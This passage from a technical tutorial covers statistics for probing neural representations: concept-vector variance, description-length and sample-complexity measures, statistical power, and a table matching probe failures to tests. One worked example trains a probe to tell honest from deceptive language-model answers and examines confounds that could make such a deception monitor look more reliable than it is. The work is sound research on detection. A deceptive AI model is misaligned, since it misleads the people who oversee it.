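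Wenkmann and Garreau recommend one large sample for estimating a direction, but several smaller ones for a TCAV score, because averaging s independent scores divides the variance by s. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that smaller samples also make each vector noisier. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that an effect near zero counts as about one half. Under their Gaussian assumptions, a single vector computed from the whole sample can then match the split method's average score without more variance. With either method, the researcher should repeat the calculation of the final number the paper will report, not only check that the direction is stable.

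### Measures of how quickly a probe learns

Accuracy at one value of n is only one point on the learning curve, and two representations can have almost the same accuracy with plenty of data even if one needs far more examples to reach it. Suppose the two clusters had the same separation and noise in 512 dimensions instead of 4,096. With 40,960 examples, a difference-of-means probe would be about 93% accurate in both cases, but to reach 90% it would need about 4,900 examples in 4,096 dimensions and only about 620 in 512.

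Description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, summarizes the whole learning curve in one number. In online coding, the sender sends the first few labels without any prediction, using log₂ K bits each for K classes. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels, use its predicted probabilities to encode the next batch, retrain with that batch included, and repeat. If the probe gave a label probability p, encoding that label takes −log₂ p bits. The total is small only if the probe predicts well after few examples.

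Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* shows why description length can be more informative than accuracy. On the lowest layer of ELMo, a nonlinear probe predicted real part-of-speech tags with 93.7% accuracy and Hewitt and Liang's random tags with 96.3%, which made the random tags look easier. But the online code was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, because the probe needed more examples to learn the random tags.

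Whitney and co-authors proposed two related measures. The one defined in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) as ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which the probe's expected loss is at most ε. The researcher chooses the required performance and measures the data needed, instead of the other way round. Their surplus description length is

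Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it) − n L\*,

where L\* is the lowest expected loss that this type of probe could achieve. It removes the unavoidable cost of overlapping classes, leaving the cost of learning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that L\* is often unknown and that the measure assumes an effectively unlimited supply of data. It substitutes the trained predictor's actual test loss, which a researcher can compute for any dataset.

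A long code or a high sample complexity suggests that the probe is learning many details rather than a simple rule. These measures require many rounds of training, and they depend on the training method as well as the representation. Overconfidence can make the code much longer. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.0001, that label adds 13 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. Logistic regression without a penalty can produce such probabilities whenever its training data are separable. None of these measures can distinguish the concept from a shortcut that is easy to learn, because such a shortcut also gives a short code.

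### How many examples to collect

When a probe scores near chance, the test set may simply have been too small to detect a signal. Hai and Li treat this as a problem of statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUROC on a balanced test set has a standard error of about 1/√(3n_test). For an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of A with a one-sided 5% test, the researcher needs about

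n_test = 6.2/(3(A − 0.5)²).

That is about 210 examples for an AUROC of 0.6 and 820 for 0.55. With cross-validated scores, the wider margin roughly doubles these numbers.

The expected AUROC may be low even when the network represents the concept clearly. In all 24 combinations of model and attribute that Hai and Li tested, AUROC was 1.000 when every sentence mentioned the attribute. When only 30% did and the others had random labels, it was 0.67–0.73. By their formula, no classifier could have exceeded about 0.755 on those data. If only 5% of texts contain any evidence, the limit is about 0.55. A null result from 200 such texts would therefore be almost no evidence about the network. The formula for n_test also assumes the probe is already trained, so it doesn't count training examples.

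Researchers more often want to compare two probes or two networks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose starting with a small pilot study. The researcher measures the difference between the two accuracies, requires the error of each probe to be below half that difference, and uses a bound from learning theory to find the number of training examples. The power of the comparison comes from simulation with McNemar's test, which uses only the test examples on which the two probes disagree:

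χ² = (a − b)²/(a + b).

Here a is the number of test examples that only the first probe gets right, and b is the number that only the second gets right. Suppose two probes classify 94 and 88 of the same 100 examples correctly, with a = 10 and b = 4. Then χ² is 2.6, below the usual threshold of 3.84, so the 6-point difference could be due to chance. If the disagreement rates stayed the same, a test with about 300 examples would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is the usual target for statistical power.

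The simulations are more useful than the recommended sizes. Zhu and colleagues found that about 16,000 training and 4,000 test examples were enough to compare two text encoders, BERT and GloVe, on identifying the tense of a sentence. Their formula recommended between 158,000 and 4.6 million training examples, depending on the pilot. The recommended size is inversely proportional to the square of the measured difference, so a small error in the pilot changes it greatly. If there is no real difference, the recommended size grows without limit, and Zhu and colleagues advise checking for this case first.

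The bound isn't a guarantee either, because the paper miscounts the possible probes. Each of the D + 1 weights can take 2³² values, so there are (2³²)^(D + 1) possible probes, but the paper uses 2³² × (D + 1). For one comparison with D = 768, the paper recommends about 22,000 examples, while the correct count would give about 7.9 million. The smaller figures may still be practical, since all the recommended sizes had enough power in the comparisons where a difference existed, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

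### A probe with 94% accuracy

Suppose a researcher has 600 answers from a language model, an honest one and a deceptive one to each of 300 questions. A difference-of-means probe is trained on 500 of the answers, using activations from a layer with 4,096 dimensions. It classifies 94 of the other 100 correctly.

The 95% interval for the probe's accuracy is about 87–97%. If the split was random, most test answers have a counterpart in the training set that answers the same question and has the opposite label, so the researcher should split the data again, keeping answers to the same question together. Cross-validation that tests each question once would use all 600 answers and narrow the interval to about 92–96%, or slightly wider because the folds share training data. Choosing the layer by its test score could matter more. If 32 layers each had a true accuracy of 88% and made independent errors,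 the best score among them on 100 test answers would average 94%.

Perfect training accuracy would be uninformative with only 500 training examples in 4,096 dimensions. If test accuracy is still 94% with a better split and an independently chosen layer, we can use the learning curve and the two halves to find what limits the probe. The next table compares two cases that both give 94% with 500 training examples. The noise is equal in all 4,096 dimensions in the first case, while in the second almost all of it lies in 100 dimensions, including the one that separates the classes.

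| | Noise in 4,096 dimensions | Noise in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 250 training examples | 89% | 93% |
| Accuracy with 1,000 training examples | 97% | 94% |
| Best possible accuracy | 99% | 95% |
| Cosine between halves of 250 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

With 100 test answers, it is hard to distinguish 89% accuracy from 93%, but the cosines are much easier to tell apart. A cosine near 0.26 would mean the classes are far apart but the direction is still poor, so more examples would help, while one near 0.87 would mean the probe has nearly reached its ceiling. Real noise will lie between these two cases, and its spectrum shows roughly where it falls.

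If the cosine is low, the researcher should keep the difference-of-means probe or use ridge regularisation while collecting more data. Switching to an unregularised Fisher probe now would barely change the accuracy, which is about 93% with equal noise. But the Fisher probe's accuracy would fall to 50% as the training set approached 4,096 examples.

None of this shows that the probe detects deception. Every deceptive answer may have come from the same instruction, in which case both halves would agree on a direction for that instruction. The researcher still needs a classifier based on words alone, an untrained network for comparison, and answers in which the model deceives for a different reason. Fifty new answers of that kind could be more informative than another 500 from the original source. If the probe's accuracy on them is 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, which is still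 small enough to show that the 94% accuracy doesn't carry over.

### Matching causes to tests

Several causes can act at once, so a probe that passes one test still needs the others. The rows below are ordered roughly from least to most work.

| Cause of failure | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related items on both sides of the split | Accuracy changes when related items stay together | Compare random and grouped splits | Split by text, question or person |
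| Layer chosen on the test set | The best layer does worse on fresh data | Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels | Choose the layer on validation data |
| Too few examples to rule out chance separation | Perfect training accuracy, even with shuffled labels | Compare n with the separability boundary | Ignore training accuracy and rely on held-out data |
| Covariance inverted near n = d | Accuracy falls as examples are added | Plot accuracy on a fine grid, with several penalties | Use ridge regularisation |
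| Poorly estimated direction | Accuracy is still rising and the halves disagree | Compute the cosine between disjoint halves | Add examples or use a simpler probe |
| Unstable leading components | A compressed probe changes from sample to sample | Compare the estimation error with the spectral gap | Add unlabelled data or change k |
| Label easy to read from the input | Simple baselines do almost as well | Probe an untrained network, and use control tasks and reverse predictivity | Claim only the advantage over the baseline |
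| Interference between concepts | Errors on new combinations of familiar concepts | Hold out known combinations | Train on more combinations or try sparse coding |
| Confound in the training data | High accuracy on the source, low or reversed accuracy elsewhere | Test on a held-out domain, then retrain there | Add examples in which the concept and the confound differ |
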